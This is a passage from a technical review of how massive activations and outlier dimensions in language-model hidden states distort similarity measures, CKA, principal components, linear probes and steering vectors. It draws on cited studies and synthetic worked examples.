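These averages mostly reflect outlier dimensions rather than massive activations, because the texts were 128 tokens long and only about 1.6 percent of random pairs include a first token. The effect of massive activations appears when first tokens are compared with one another. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens in other positions.

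Mean pooling, which averages a sentence's token vectors into one, does not remove an outlier dimension. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) mean-pooled token vectors from the multilingual model XLM-R, excluding special tokens. At layer 8, random sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and dimension 588 contributed 0.77 of that. At the output layer, the average was 0.99, and the same dimension contributed 0.89.

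### Measurements on nineteen text encoders

A text encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector so that systems such as search engines can compare sentences. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen encoders on seven data sets, using nineteen ways of scoring the similarity of two vectors. For each encoder, it also measured the share of total variance in the single dimension that varies most. The values for six of the encoders follow.

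| Encoder | Sentence vector | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | average of tokens | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | last token | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | average of tokens | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | last token | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | average of tokens | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | average of tokens | 0.696 | 0.2% |

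Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the data sets' labels, such as human similarity ratings. In the nine encoders whose top dimension held more than 1 percent of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved this correlation by 0.055 on average. Comparing only the rank order of the entries gave almost all of this gain, because ranking ignores how much larger the largest entry is than the others. In the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.001.

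The average cosine between random sentences is a poor indicator of whether cosine similarity works well in a model. The average is higher in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, but E5-large's variance is well spread across dimensions and cosine works as well as any alternative. In Qwen2.5-7B, other measures outperform cosine by 0.067. Dimensions with large variation distort comparisons, while a constant offset raises the average cosine without necessarily doing so. The share of variance in such high-variation dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from switching measures.

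To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions of highest variance. In the nine affected encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. This is good evidence that a few directions are responsible, although removing them also removes anything else they encode. In the other ten encoders, the same step made cosine slightly worse.

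The study concerns dominant dimensions in general and provides little evidence about massive tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B represent a sentence by its last token, so the first token's massive activations do not enter the comparison directly. GPT-2 averages all tokens, so its first token may contribute to its extreme figures, but Parupudi did not separate that effect from the others.

### A synthetic example with massive tokens

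To illustrate the effect of massive tokens, suppose hidden states have 4,096 entries, drawn at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. An ordinary state has a length of about $s = 0.3 \times \sqrt{4096} = 19.2$. A massive token has the same kind of random entries, except that two fixed dimensions hold 2,600 and 1,500, which gives it a length of about $M = 3{,}002$. These sizes are close to those in Llama 2 7B.

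Two ordinary tokens with unrelated content have a cosine near 0. Two massive tokens with equally unrelated content have

$$\cos \approx \frac{M^2}{M^2 + s^2} = \frac{9{,}010{,}000}{9{,}010{,}369} \approx 0.99996.$$

When two tokens both have massive activations in the same two dimensions, their other 4,094 entries could be identical or entirely different, and the cosine similarity would change only in the fifth decimal place. When only one of the tokens has massive activations, the cosine depends almost entirely on the ordinary token's values in those two dimensions.

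Now suppose that an analyst averages each text over its $n$ tokens, one of which is massive. The two massive entries add up to the same vector in every text, while the random entries partly cancel. For two texts of equal length with unrelated content,

$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_A, \bar{\mathbf{h}}_B) \approx \frac{M^2}{M^2 + n s^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.996 for texts of 100 tokens, 0.96 for 1,000 and 0.71 for 10,000. The massive token dominates the average over 100 tokens because its squared length is about 24,000 times that of an ordinary token. Short texts therefore look more alike than long ones for reasons unrelated to their content.

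A massive token also looks stable from layer to layer. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 19.2 at right angles to each token's hidden state. The cosine between the states before and after the layer is 0.71 for an ordinary token and 0.99998 for the massive token, although the update is equally large for both. The high cosine correctly indicates that the next block will receive almost the same input, because RMSNorm preserves the dominance of the large entries, but it doesn't show that the layer did nothing at that position. The average state over a text of 100 tokens looks stable for the same reason. If a layer replaced the random entries of every token but left the two massive entries unchanged, the average would still have a cosine of 0.996 with its earlier value.

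### A mean shared by all tokens

An offset that all tokens share has the opposite effect on length. Let every hidden state be $\mathbf{h}_i = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sigma \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the shared mean and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ is random noise with variance 1 in each dimension. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ intact but shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine between two texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens:

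$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\bar{\mathbf{x}}, \bar{\mathbf{y}})] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}.$$

The cosine rises with the length of either text. With $\rho = 1$, the cosine is 0.5 for two single tokens, 0.91 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.99 for two texts of 100 tokens, even though the texts share only the offset. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the dependence on length using random vectors instead of a language model.

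They then looked for the effect in research claiming that code models represent other programming languages in a form close to Python. They used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and averaged cosines over the middle layers of four code models. "Python proximity" was the cosine between the Python solution and the solution in another language, minus the average cosine between that language and the remaining ones. The length ratio (the shortest token count divided by the longest) alone explained 72 percent of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75 percent in its Python version, 67 percent in CodeLlama-13B and 52 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Adding syntax tree depth and the share of tokens in common as predictors improved the fit by at most one percentage point.

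In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in cosine similarity across 442 pairs of English and French sentences, and 33 percent across 428 English and German pairs. These correlations fit the formula, but solutions or translations of similar length might have similar hidden states for other reasons.

Mitra and Kumar's formula does not support their explanation that Python's short solutions inflate its similarity to other languages. In the formula, a shorter text has a lower cosine. With $\rho$ at about 41, the value from their random-vector test, a 100-token Python solution and a 200-token Java solution would have a cosine of 0.77, while two 200-token solutions in Java and Go would have 0.83. Correcting for length should therefore bring Python closer to the other languages. A massive first token would make short solutions look more similar, but it would also make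 Python's proximity fall as the lengths became more equal, whereas Mitra and Kumar found that it rose.

The paper also claims that the length effect grows with anisotropy. However, $\rho$ measures the noise relative to the shared mean, so it shrinks as hidden states become more anisotropic. When $\rho$ is 0.01, even single tokens have a cosine of 0.99, so greater length can barely raise it. In the paper's random-vector test, single tokens had a cosine of only about 0.02. The paper is still right to warn that pooled cosines are not comparable across lengths when the tokens share a mean.

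### Centred kernel alignment

Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of pooled cosine. CKA compares two sets of hidden states for matching tokens, for example from two layers or two models. The analyst puts each set into a matrix with one row per token, subtracts the column means, and computes the dot products between all pairs of rows. This gives a matrix $G_X$ for one set and $G_Y$ for the other, and CKA is the cosine between them. In the form given by *xKV* (2025),

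$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_X G_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_Y^2)}}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one set or multiplying all its entries by the same number doesn't change the score (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). Subtracting the means also removes any offset that all tokens share.

Mitra and Kumar go further, incorrectly claiming that CKA is invariant under every invertible linear transformation and that a shift along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is one of these. Multiplying a single dimension by 1,000 is an invertible linear transformation, and it can make that dimension dominate both the dot products and the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists sensitivity to unequal feature scaling as a property of linear CKA. A shift is not a linear transformation, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because the features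 are centred. Mitra and Kumar's printed formula has no centring step, and their limitations section describes the measure as not invariant to shifts. Without centring, a large shared mean would push CKA towards 1.

Centring does not remove a massive token. In the synthetic example, subtracting the mean from 100 tokens shortens the massive state by 1 percent and gives each of the others a small component in the opposite direction. If the massive token is in the same row of both sets, the two matrices of dot products are nearly identical up to scale, and CKA exceeds 0.9999 even when all the ordinary content is unrelated. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which compares a model's responses to the same query under different system prompts, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compares training runs, both centre the columns. Centring protects their comparisons against a shared offset but would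 not protect them against a massive token in the matched rows. *Unraveling Syntax* cautions that a high CKA does not identify which features two models share.

This casts doubt on the CKA of 0.9997 that Mitra and Kumar report for Mistral-7B in both French and German, which they interpret as almost complete convergence between languages. They matched tokens that appear in both sentences, such as names and punctuation, and required at least three matches. If the matched tokens included BOS or another token with massive activations, one dominant direction could explain the score. They do not say whether they excluded BOS, so this explanation is an inference.

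The small number of tokens may also explain the high score. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so any two small sets of them produce similar matrices of dot products. For two sets of $n$ independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions, centred CKA is approximately $d/(d + n)$. With Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions and three tokens, that is about 0.999. Real hidden states are not independent random vectors, so the formula doesn't predict their score, but it suggests that a score near 1 means little with so few tokens. Mitra and Kumar could test both explanations by dropping massive tokens and computing CKA for sentences that are not translations of each other.

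The same doubts apply to Mitra and Kumar's evidence that length does not affect CKA. In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1 percent of the variance in CKA, but nearly all sentence pairs scored close to the maximum. The code models give a more informative comparison. In CodeLlama-7B, all three predictors together explained 13 percent of the variance in Python proximity measured with CKA, compared with 72 percent for cosine, and the coefficient for length changed sign. But the average CKA between Python and the other languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. Such a large gap between related models could reflect different massive tokens as easily as different degrees of convergence.

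### Principal components and compression valleys

In many models, hidden states appear to occupy far fewer dimensions in the middle layers than before or after them, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single massive token is enough to produce it. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states of one text, without centring. The squared singular values $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$ divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, with as much as possible in the first. If the massive token has length $M$ and the squared lengths of all other tokens add up to $R$, then

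$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M^2 + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M^2 + R} \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M^2}{R}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average squared cosine between the other tokens and the massive token, weighted by their squared lengths. The bound follows because the squared projections of all rows onto the massive token's direction add up to $M^2 + \alpha R$, and the direction with the largest such sum must reach at least that value.

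To measure compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the entropy of the shares $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / (M^2 + R)$, which is low when a few directions hold most of the total:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The exponential of $H$ is a common definition of effective rank, the number of directions that the data seem to spread across. In the synthetic example with 100 tokens, the first direction holds 99.6 percent of the total and the effective rank is at most about 1.05. Removing the massive token, with the other 99 states unchanged, raises the effective rank to about 98.

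Principal component analysis first subtracts the mean, which removes an offset shared by all tokens but hardly affects a rare massive token. In the synthetic example, the first component (PC1) still accounts for 99.6 percent of the variance and points from the ordinary tokens towards the massive one. Even if only one token in 1,000 were massive, PC1 would account for 96 percent.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component similarly dominates in real models. In the middle layers of ten models, it accounted for between 70 percent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. When they excluded the first position, its share fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so excluding the first token is not always enough.

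Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked entropy, the length of the BOS state and the share of heads with a sink at BOS across the layers of six models. Changes in BOS length and changes in entropy correlated at −0.9 on average. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy nearly equalled the upper bound. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance in length differently, because its BOS state was long from the start and the other tokens' states became shorter.

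Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's output at BOS only in Llama 3 8B. The BOS state stayed within twice the length of the others, entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sinks at BOS disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when all the stages were removed. They also mention exceptions in which the sinks remained after the compression was gone.

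The proof and the intervention support the claim that massive activations cause low measured entropy. They don't show that the model compresses the information in its ordinary tokens, because every measurement includes the BOS row, which can produce the low entropy on its own. Testing for that compression would require recomputing the entropy without massive tokens. Delisle and Tan's result for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that much of the apparent compression in that model would then disappear.

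Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless connect the valley to how useful each layer is. They trained linear classifiers on hidden states from every layer of five models, and accuracy was highest in the middle layers. On 32 embedding tasks, such as retrieval and clustering, the best layers were between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the model and outperformed early and late layers by 10 to 20 percent. But next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. They conclude that compression helps embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail.

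The match in depth is weak evidence for this conclusion. The BOS state is the same in every text, so any benefit must come from the ordinary tokens, perhaps because sinks limit how much these tokens mix. The entropy of the whole matrix does not measure that mixing. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a different pattern in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Evo's hidden states compress sharply at layer 11, but the study recommends layer 10, just before the compression. That choice rests partly on geometry and numerical stability rather than accuracy alone, but it does suggest that low effective rank is not a reliable guide to the best layer for embeddings.

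## How probes and difference-of-means directions go wrong

When an analyst learns a concept direction from stored hidden states, the result depends on which tokens supply those states. The extreme case is a BOS token that opens every text. Because of the causal mask, its hidden state is the same vector $\mathbf{h}$ in both classes, so the difference of means is $\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h} = 0$. A logistic probe does no better. It assigns the same probability $p$ to every text, and with $N$ training texts, $N_+$ of them positive, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

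$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p - y_i)\,\mathbf{h} = (Np - N_+)\,\mathbf{h},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The gradient vanishes when $p = N_+/N$, so the probe learns only the proportion of positive texts.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways to turn a passage into one vector, including reading only the first token. It covered 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, and measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The first token scored 0.500 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.498 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.507 in Mistral-7B. A rule named after BERT's classification token averaged 0.66, so it can't have read a fixed BOS state. A score clearly above chance at a supposedly fixed position is a sign that the state there varies between texts.

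Rounding errors can leave a tiny nonzero difference between the class means. Scaling this difference to unit length hides how small it was, so the result looks like any other direction.

Without a BOS token, a probe on the first hidden state can learn which words tend to begin texts in each class. The BOS state can also become informative if the analyst changes the model. After Zhu and colleagues let BOS attend to the prompt at one layer, probes could identify the prompt from the BOS state. Later layers also attended less to BOS and more to the prompt's content.

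### How text length enters an averaged direction

Many analysts average a text's hidden states before they compare classes. Suppose that one token in each text contains a fixed massive part $\mathbf{m}$ of length $M$. In a text of $n$ tokens it contributes $\mathbf{m}/n$ to the average, so the difference of means is

$$\mathbf{v} = \left( \mathbb{E}_+\!\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\right] - \mathbb{E}_-\!\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\right] \right) \mathbf{m} + \Delta\mathbf{c}.$$

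The expectations are averages over the texts of each class, and $\Delta\mathbf{c}$ is the difference in content.

In the previous section's synthetic example, $M = 3{,}002$. If the positive texts have 50 tokens and the negative ones 100, the massive part contributes a vector of length 60 to the positive class average and one of length 30 to the negative class average, a difference of 30. If the content difference has length 3 and is perpendicular to $\mathbf{m}$, the massive part accounts for $30^2/(30^2 + 3^2)$, or 99 percent, of the direction's squared length.

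Such a direction scores new texts mainly by their length. With the direction scaled to unit norm, removing one ordinary token from a 100-token text changes its score by about 0.30, roughly as much as the entire content difference between the classes does. If the test set has the same length imbalance as the training set, the direction still separates the classes almost perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't reveal the error.

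Drawing both classes from texts with the same distribution of lengths helps, but the two samples will still differ in length by chance. Suppose every text in both classes is equally likely to have 50 or 100 tokens. Massive activations then typically account for about 5 percent of the direction's squared length with 1,000 texts per class, 33 percent with 100 and 76 percent with 16. Small sets of contrasting prompts therefore need closely matched lengths.

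Punctuation can leak into the direction in the same way. In models where delimiters can have massive activations, their contribution to the average depends on the share of massive tokens in the text. Llama 2 7B has one massive token in most texts, but a full stop or newline adds a second, whose hidden state has about a third of the norm of the first. BOS matters too, because Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with it. In that model, a direction learned with BOS and used without it will be applied to averages that lack the massive component.

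Agarwal controlled for length in most of the benchmark. Passages have 300 to 500 tokens for all but two concepts. For seven concepts, most of the negative passages are rewritten versions of the positive ones, and the two versions may differ by at most 25 tokens. With $M = 3{,}002$, that difference changes the massive part of the average by no more than 0.77. The other ten concepts have no such pairing, and if one class had 300 tokens per passage and the other 500, the massive parts would differ by 4.0, more than the content difference in the example.

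### When the massive part cancels

Subtracting one class mean from the other removes anything both contain in equal amounts, so massive tokens are harmless if all texts have the same length and the same massive tokens. They are also harmless in layers before the step-up block, where the extreme values do not exist yet.

Another safe choice is to take one ordinary token from the same position in every text, as Panickssery and colleagues did with the answer letter. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this to study whether a reasoning model has decided to call an external tool, such as a search function, before it begins to reason. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token and computed a difference of means there. AUROC exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations of two models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) and two benchmarks, and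 0.95 in three. A first token with massive activations could not distort these directions because its hidden state was not in the data.

Even at a fixed position, the norm of hidden states can differ between data sets. GLM-Z1-9B's hidden states had a much larger norm on one benchmark than in the other settings, so Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering multipliers of up to 30 there instead of 12. A chat prompt often ends with a newline or special marker, and an analyst should check whether that token has massive activations. If it has them in every prompt, their constant part still cancels in the difference of means.

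### Scale and the training of linear probes

A linear probe can ignore a constant vector $\mathbf{m}$ added to every hidden state, because

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{m}) + b = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + (b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{m}),$$

and the fitted offset $b$ can absorb the last term. A probe without an offset, like the one in the formula that Esakkiraja and colleagues print, can even use a constant dimension as a substitute. If the dimension always holds 1,000, a weight of 0.002 on it acts as an offset of 2.

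A large feature causes more trouble if it varies between texts. Most probes minimise the prediction error plus an L2 penalty, $\lambda \|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, which discourages large weights. If a feature has standard deviation $s$, changing the score by $\beta$ for each standard deviation takes a weight of $\beta/s$, which adds $\lambda \beta^2/s^2$ to the penalty. Using a feature with a large spread therefore adds little penalty.

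In the length example, the massive part of the average is 60 for the short texts and 30 for the long ones, which gives a standard deviation of 15 if both are equally common. An ordinary entry averaged over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.03. Giving the ordinary entry the same effect on the score incurs a penalty 250,000 times higher. If length differs between the classes, the probe will rely on it long before content. If length is unrelated to class, the probe can learn to give the massive dimension almost no weight. A difference of means can't do this, because it weights every dimension in proportion to the observed gap between the class means.

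Large differences in scale also slow training. In plain gradient descent, the direction in which the loss curves most limits the step size, and the curvature along each dimension is roughly proportional to the mean square of its values. If one entry is always 30 and ordinary entries are around 0.03, the curvature is about a million times greater along the large entry. A step small enough for that entry closes about a millionth of the remaining gap along an ordinary dimension, so 10,000 steps close only about 1 percent. A fully trained probe can absorb the constant entry in its offset, but the constant can slow training so much that the probe never reaches that point. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each dimension reduce this problem.

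In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer's hidden states, both in an ordinary model and in one whose attention outputs pass through a learned gate, which greatly reduces massive activations. Under a fixed training budget, the probes on layers 8 to 28 of the ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Once they trained the probes to convergence, the two models had comparable losses, and leaving out the first position gave a similar result. After a further test with standardised dimensions, they attributed the early failure to optimisation rather than missing information.

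This is direct evidence that massive activations can make a probe fail on information that is linearly available. It also weakens claims that a middle layer lacks some property when the only support is a probe trained for a fixed number of steps. The effect may be smaller in typical concept studies, which fit two-class probes on a few hundred texts. The probes here had to predict one of many thousands of tokens, which is harder to fit.

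### Scoring every token

Some analysts learn a direction at one position, apply it to every token, and take the largest score as the score of the text. A single massive token can determine this maximum. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with any given vector. A massive token of length 3,002 then scores about ±47, while an ordinary token of length 19.2 scores only 9.6 even at a cosine of 0.5.

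When a text's score is the maximum over its token scores, a massive token that scores +47 always determines that score. If that token is a fixed BOS token, every text gets the same score and AUROC falls to 0.5. A massive token that scores −47 does no harm because it is never the maximum. Training the probe only on last tokens does not prevent the failure at +47, because the massive dimensions hold ordinary values at those tokens and training does not discourage the probe from putting weight on them.

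*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests directions learned at the last token by scoring either the last token alone or every token and taking the maximum. Taking the maximum was worse in all six cases, and lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The paper concludes that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to scoring every token. Tokens with massive activations could contribute to this loss, but a fixed BOS token can't have set the maximum in every text, because AUROC would then have dropped to chance.

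Unlike taking the maximum, averaging linear token scores brings back the dependence on length, because the result equals the score of the averaged hidden state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this average as one of its options, along with the last token and an attention probe. All three use only the tokens inside a "detection mask". An attention probe scores each token with a learned query vector and turns the scores into weights through a softmax, so a massive token can take nearly all of the weight or nearly none, depending on the sign of its score. A mask that covers only the model's response excludes the first token of the prompt, but not massive delimiters in the response.

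Taking the maximum over tokens separately for each entry of the hidden state is usually safer than taking the maximum of the token scores. In each massive dimension where its value is positive, a fixed massive token sets the maximum to the same large value for every text, and this constant cancels in a difference of means. In most other dimensions, the maximum comes from other tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) warns that this kind of pooling is more sensitive to outliers than averaging. Yet it performed best at detecting social and governance topics in text, two of the paper's three tasks, while the last token was best for environmental topics. The paper suggests that the maximum preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens.

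### Information held at delimiters

Excluding all punctuation would avoid delimiters with massive activations, but it can also discard useful information. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found information about truth in hidden states at punctuation marks, and Tigges and colleagues found information about sentiment there. A full stop can attend to the whole preceding sentence, so its hidden state could plausibly hold a summary of it.

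Later tests suggest that the importance of punctuation tokens depends on the model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on these tokens at different layers to check whether they were necessary and sufficient for maintaining the model's performance. In GPT-2, they were both necessary and sufficient in several layers. The same was true to a much smaller extent in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

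*LLM-Microscope* (2025) also infers that models store context in punctuation, articles and other function words. Removing these tokens from the input lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts. The experiment can't establish this by itself, because removing the tokens also makes the text ungrammatical and sometimes changes its meaning.

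These findings seem at first to conflict with how RMSNorm suppresses the ordinary entries of a massive delimiter. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state of a massive full stop or newline has a length of about 930, compared with about 13 for a typical token, so RMSNorm leaves the delimiter's ordinary entries about 70 times smaller than a typical token's. A summary in those entries has little effect on the next block unless the block's weights amplify it strongly.

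The two may be compatible because most delimiters do not have massive activations. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, so they don't prevent its punctuation from carrying information. In Llama 2 7B, the only delimiter that has them is the first full stop or newline. A study that pools many full stops can find useful information even if the few with massive activations contribute none. But this does not explain why Chauhan and colleagues' results differ between models. In several Gemma models, massive activations disappear without BOS, yet punctuation in the Gemma model they tested was neither necessary nor sufficient.

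The layer also matters because information in a massive delimiter's other entries is suppressed only between the step-up block and the step-down block.

A probe reads the raw hidden state, whereas the model's next block reads the normalised one. If the massive entries are constant, a probe can absorb them into its offset and recover a small signal from the other entries. It may therefore succeed at a delimiter with massive activations even if the model hardly uses that signal at the same layer. To check whether Llama 2 7B uses the signal, an analyst could train the same probe on the first full stop and on later ones, then swap the non-massive entries between texts and measure the effect on the output.

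### Comparisons of token choices

Most comparisons of token choice were designed to find the best position for detecting or steering a concept. In Agarwal's benchmark, a window-based rule called hierarchical pooling did best, with an average AUROC of 0.780. The mean over all tokens scored 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. So averaging works about as well as using the last token when lengths are similar, despite the tokens with extreme values.

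These averages need some caution. Four concepts, all with paired passages, scored between 0.39 and 0.41. With about 1,400 training passages each, those scores are clearly below chance, though Agarwal describes them as near it. Cross-validation may have caused this by putting a passage in the training data and its almost identical rewrite, with the opposite label, in the test data. It is also unclear which method produced the ranking, because Agarwal describes a logistic probe but the average over all 19 rules matches the figure given elsewhere for difference of means. The method matters because only the probe can learn to ignore irrelevant variation in length.

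*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tests difference-of-means directions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On one data set, averaging over the last five or ten tokens, or over only the question's tokens, was often as good at middle layers as using the last token. On another, averaging was less stable and often worse, especially in Qwen3-32B. So the best choice of tokens depends on both the data and the model.

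For steering, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied the text and the tokens that supply the hidden states and kept the steering procedure the same. They used instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. A steered answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The average success rates were:

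| Text that supplies the hidden states | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| The same prompt and an answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model preparing the behaviour at the last token of a prompt, just before the answer, whereas by the last token of an answer the behaviour has already occurred. The result does not depend on choosing the best settings after the fact, because the last prompt token still beat the mean of answer-only texts by 0.20 to 0.29 in each model when they selected layers and strengths on separate questions.

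Massive tokens don't explain this pattern well. The mean covers every token except padding, including any massive ones, so if they were the main problem, it should do worse than the last token in every row. With a prompt and an answer, it does much better. Massive tokens could still have lowered some of the mean's scores, but Ye and colleagues did not compute the mean without them.

A shared component can matter a lot even at an ordinary token. For each prompt, the improved method takes the last hidden state and subtracts the last hidden state of a shortened version, which keeps the final question and the start of the answer but drops the instruction and examples. The two states had average cosines between 0.55 and 0.82, so they had much in common apart from the target behaviour. In Gemma, a plain average of the full states succeeded in 29 percent of cases. Subtracting states from contrasting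 prompts raised this to 60 percent, and subtracting states from the shortened prompts raised it to 86 percent. The same subtraction would remove a massive component at that position if it were the same in both states.

None of these experiments compares the same average with and without its massive tokens, so they can't show how much of the difference between token choices comes from extreme values. The probe experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest because it leaves out the first position, but it concerns next-token prediction, not a concept direction.

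A related problem occurs when a few training examples, rather than a few tokens, have unusually long difference vectors. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes 500 difference vectors for each of 20 concepts, from hidden states averaged over the model's responses. If 25 of the 500 were ten times as long as the rest, they would make up 5 percent of the examples but 34 percent of the total length. The paper therefore compares the usual average with one in which every difference vector has length 1.

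In Gemma 3 27B, the unit-length version improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts and lowered it by at most one point on a 100-point scale for the rest. Concepts whose difference vectors varied more in length tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.65. The largest gain, 6.54 points, came from steering the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few examples had difference vectors about ten times as long as the others. This relationship did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, whose difference vectors varied less in length.

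This result concerns examples whose average activation has a large norm, and is not evidence about massive tokens. The two could overlap, since smaller Gemma 3 models have massive activations at some ordinary words, and a response that contains such a word might have an average with an unusually large norm. Checking the examples with the largest norms token by token would show whether they contain massive activations.

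Difference vectors that agree with one another can still contain a leak. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that across 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, steering was more reliable when the training differences pointed in similar directions. But differences that mainly reflect text length also point in similar directions. In the example with texts of 50 and 100 tokens, every pair contributes the same massive difference of length 30, so the vectors can look consistent even if their content differences are unrelated.

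## What happens when a steering vector is added

Because RMSNorm rescales the hidden state before the next attention or feed-forward block, that block responds to a steering vector only through the change in direction. If the vector $\mathbf{v}$ is at right angles to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, it turns the state by

$$\theta = \arctan \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}.$$

In the synthetic example used above, ordinary tokens have length 19.2 and massive tokens have length 3,002. A steering vector of length 20 turns an ordinary token by 46 degrees and a massive token by 0.4 degrees. After RMSNorm, which gives both states length 64, the ordinary state has moved by about 50 and the massive state by about 0.4. These figures follow from the arithmetic of RMSNorm, and none of the experiments below measures them directly.

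This difference does not show up in the raw residual stream, where projecting the hidden states onto $\mathbf{v}$ gives the same increase of 20 at both tokens. The vector also stays in the stream at the massive token. Once the step-down block has cancelled the massive activations, the state has an ordinary length again and the vector makes up a large part of it. In Llama 2 7B this happens in layer 31 of 32, so only the last layer would receive the vector at full strength at that token.

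A steering vector can contain massive dimensions, for example because text length leaked into a difference of means. If the vector points entirely along the massive direction, it increases the massive token's norm from 3,002 to 3,022 without changing its direction, but it gives each ordinary token a cosine of about 0.72 with the massive direction. Anand and colleagues created a new sink by turning an ordinary token all the way towards BOS, so such a vector might make steered tokens compete with the original sink for attention.

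### Additions before the step-up block

Before the step-up block, the first token's hidden state still has an ordinary length, so a steering vector can change its direction as easily as any other token's. The size of the massive activations depends on the squared cosine between the block's input and the trigger direction $\mathbf{s}$. If the first token's state has length 19.2 and a cosine of 0.5 with $\mathbf{s}$, its component along $\mathbf{s}$ is 9.6. A steering vector with a component of −9.6 along $\mathbf{s}$ would cancel this and remove the trigger. Even a vector of length 20 at right angles to both the state and $\mathbf{s}$ would lower the cosine to 0.35 and cut the massive activations by about half.

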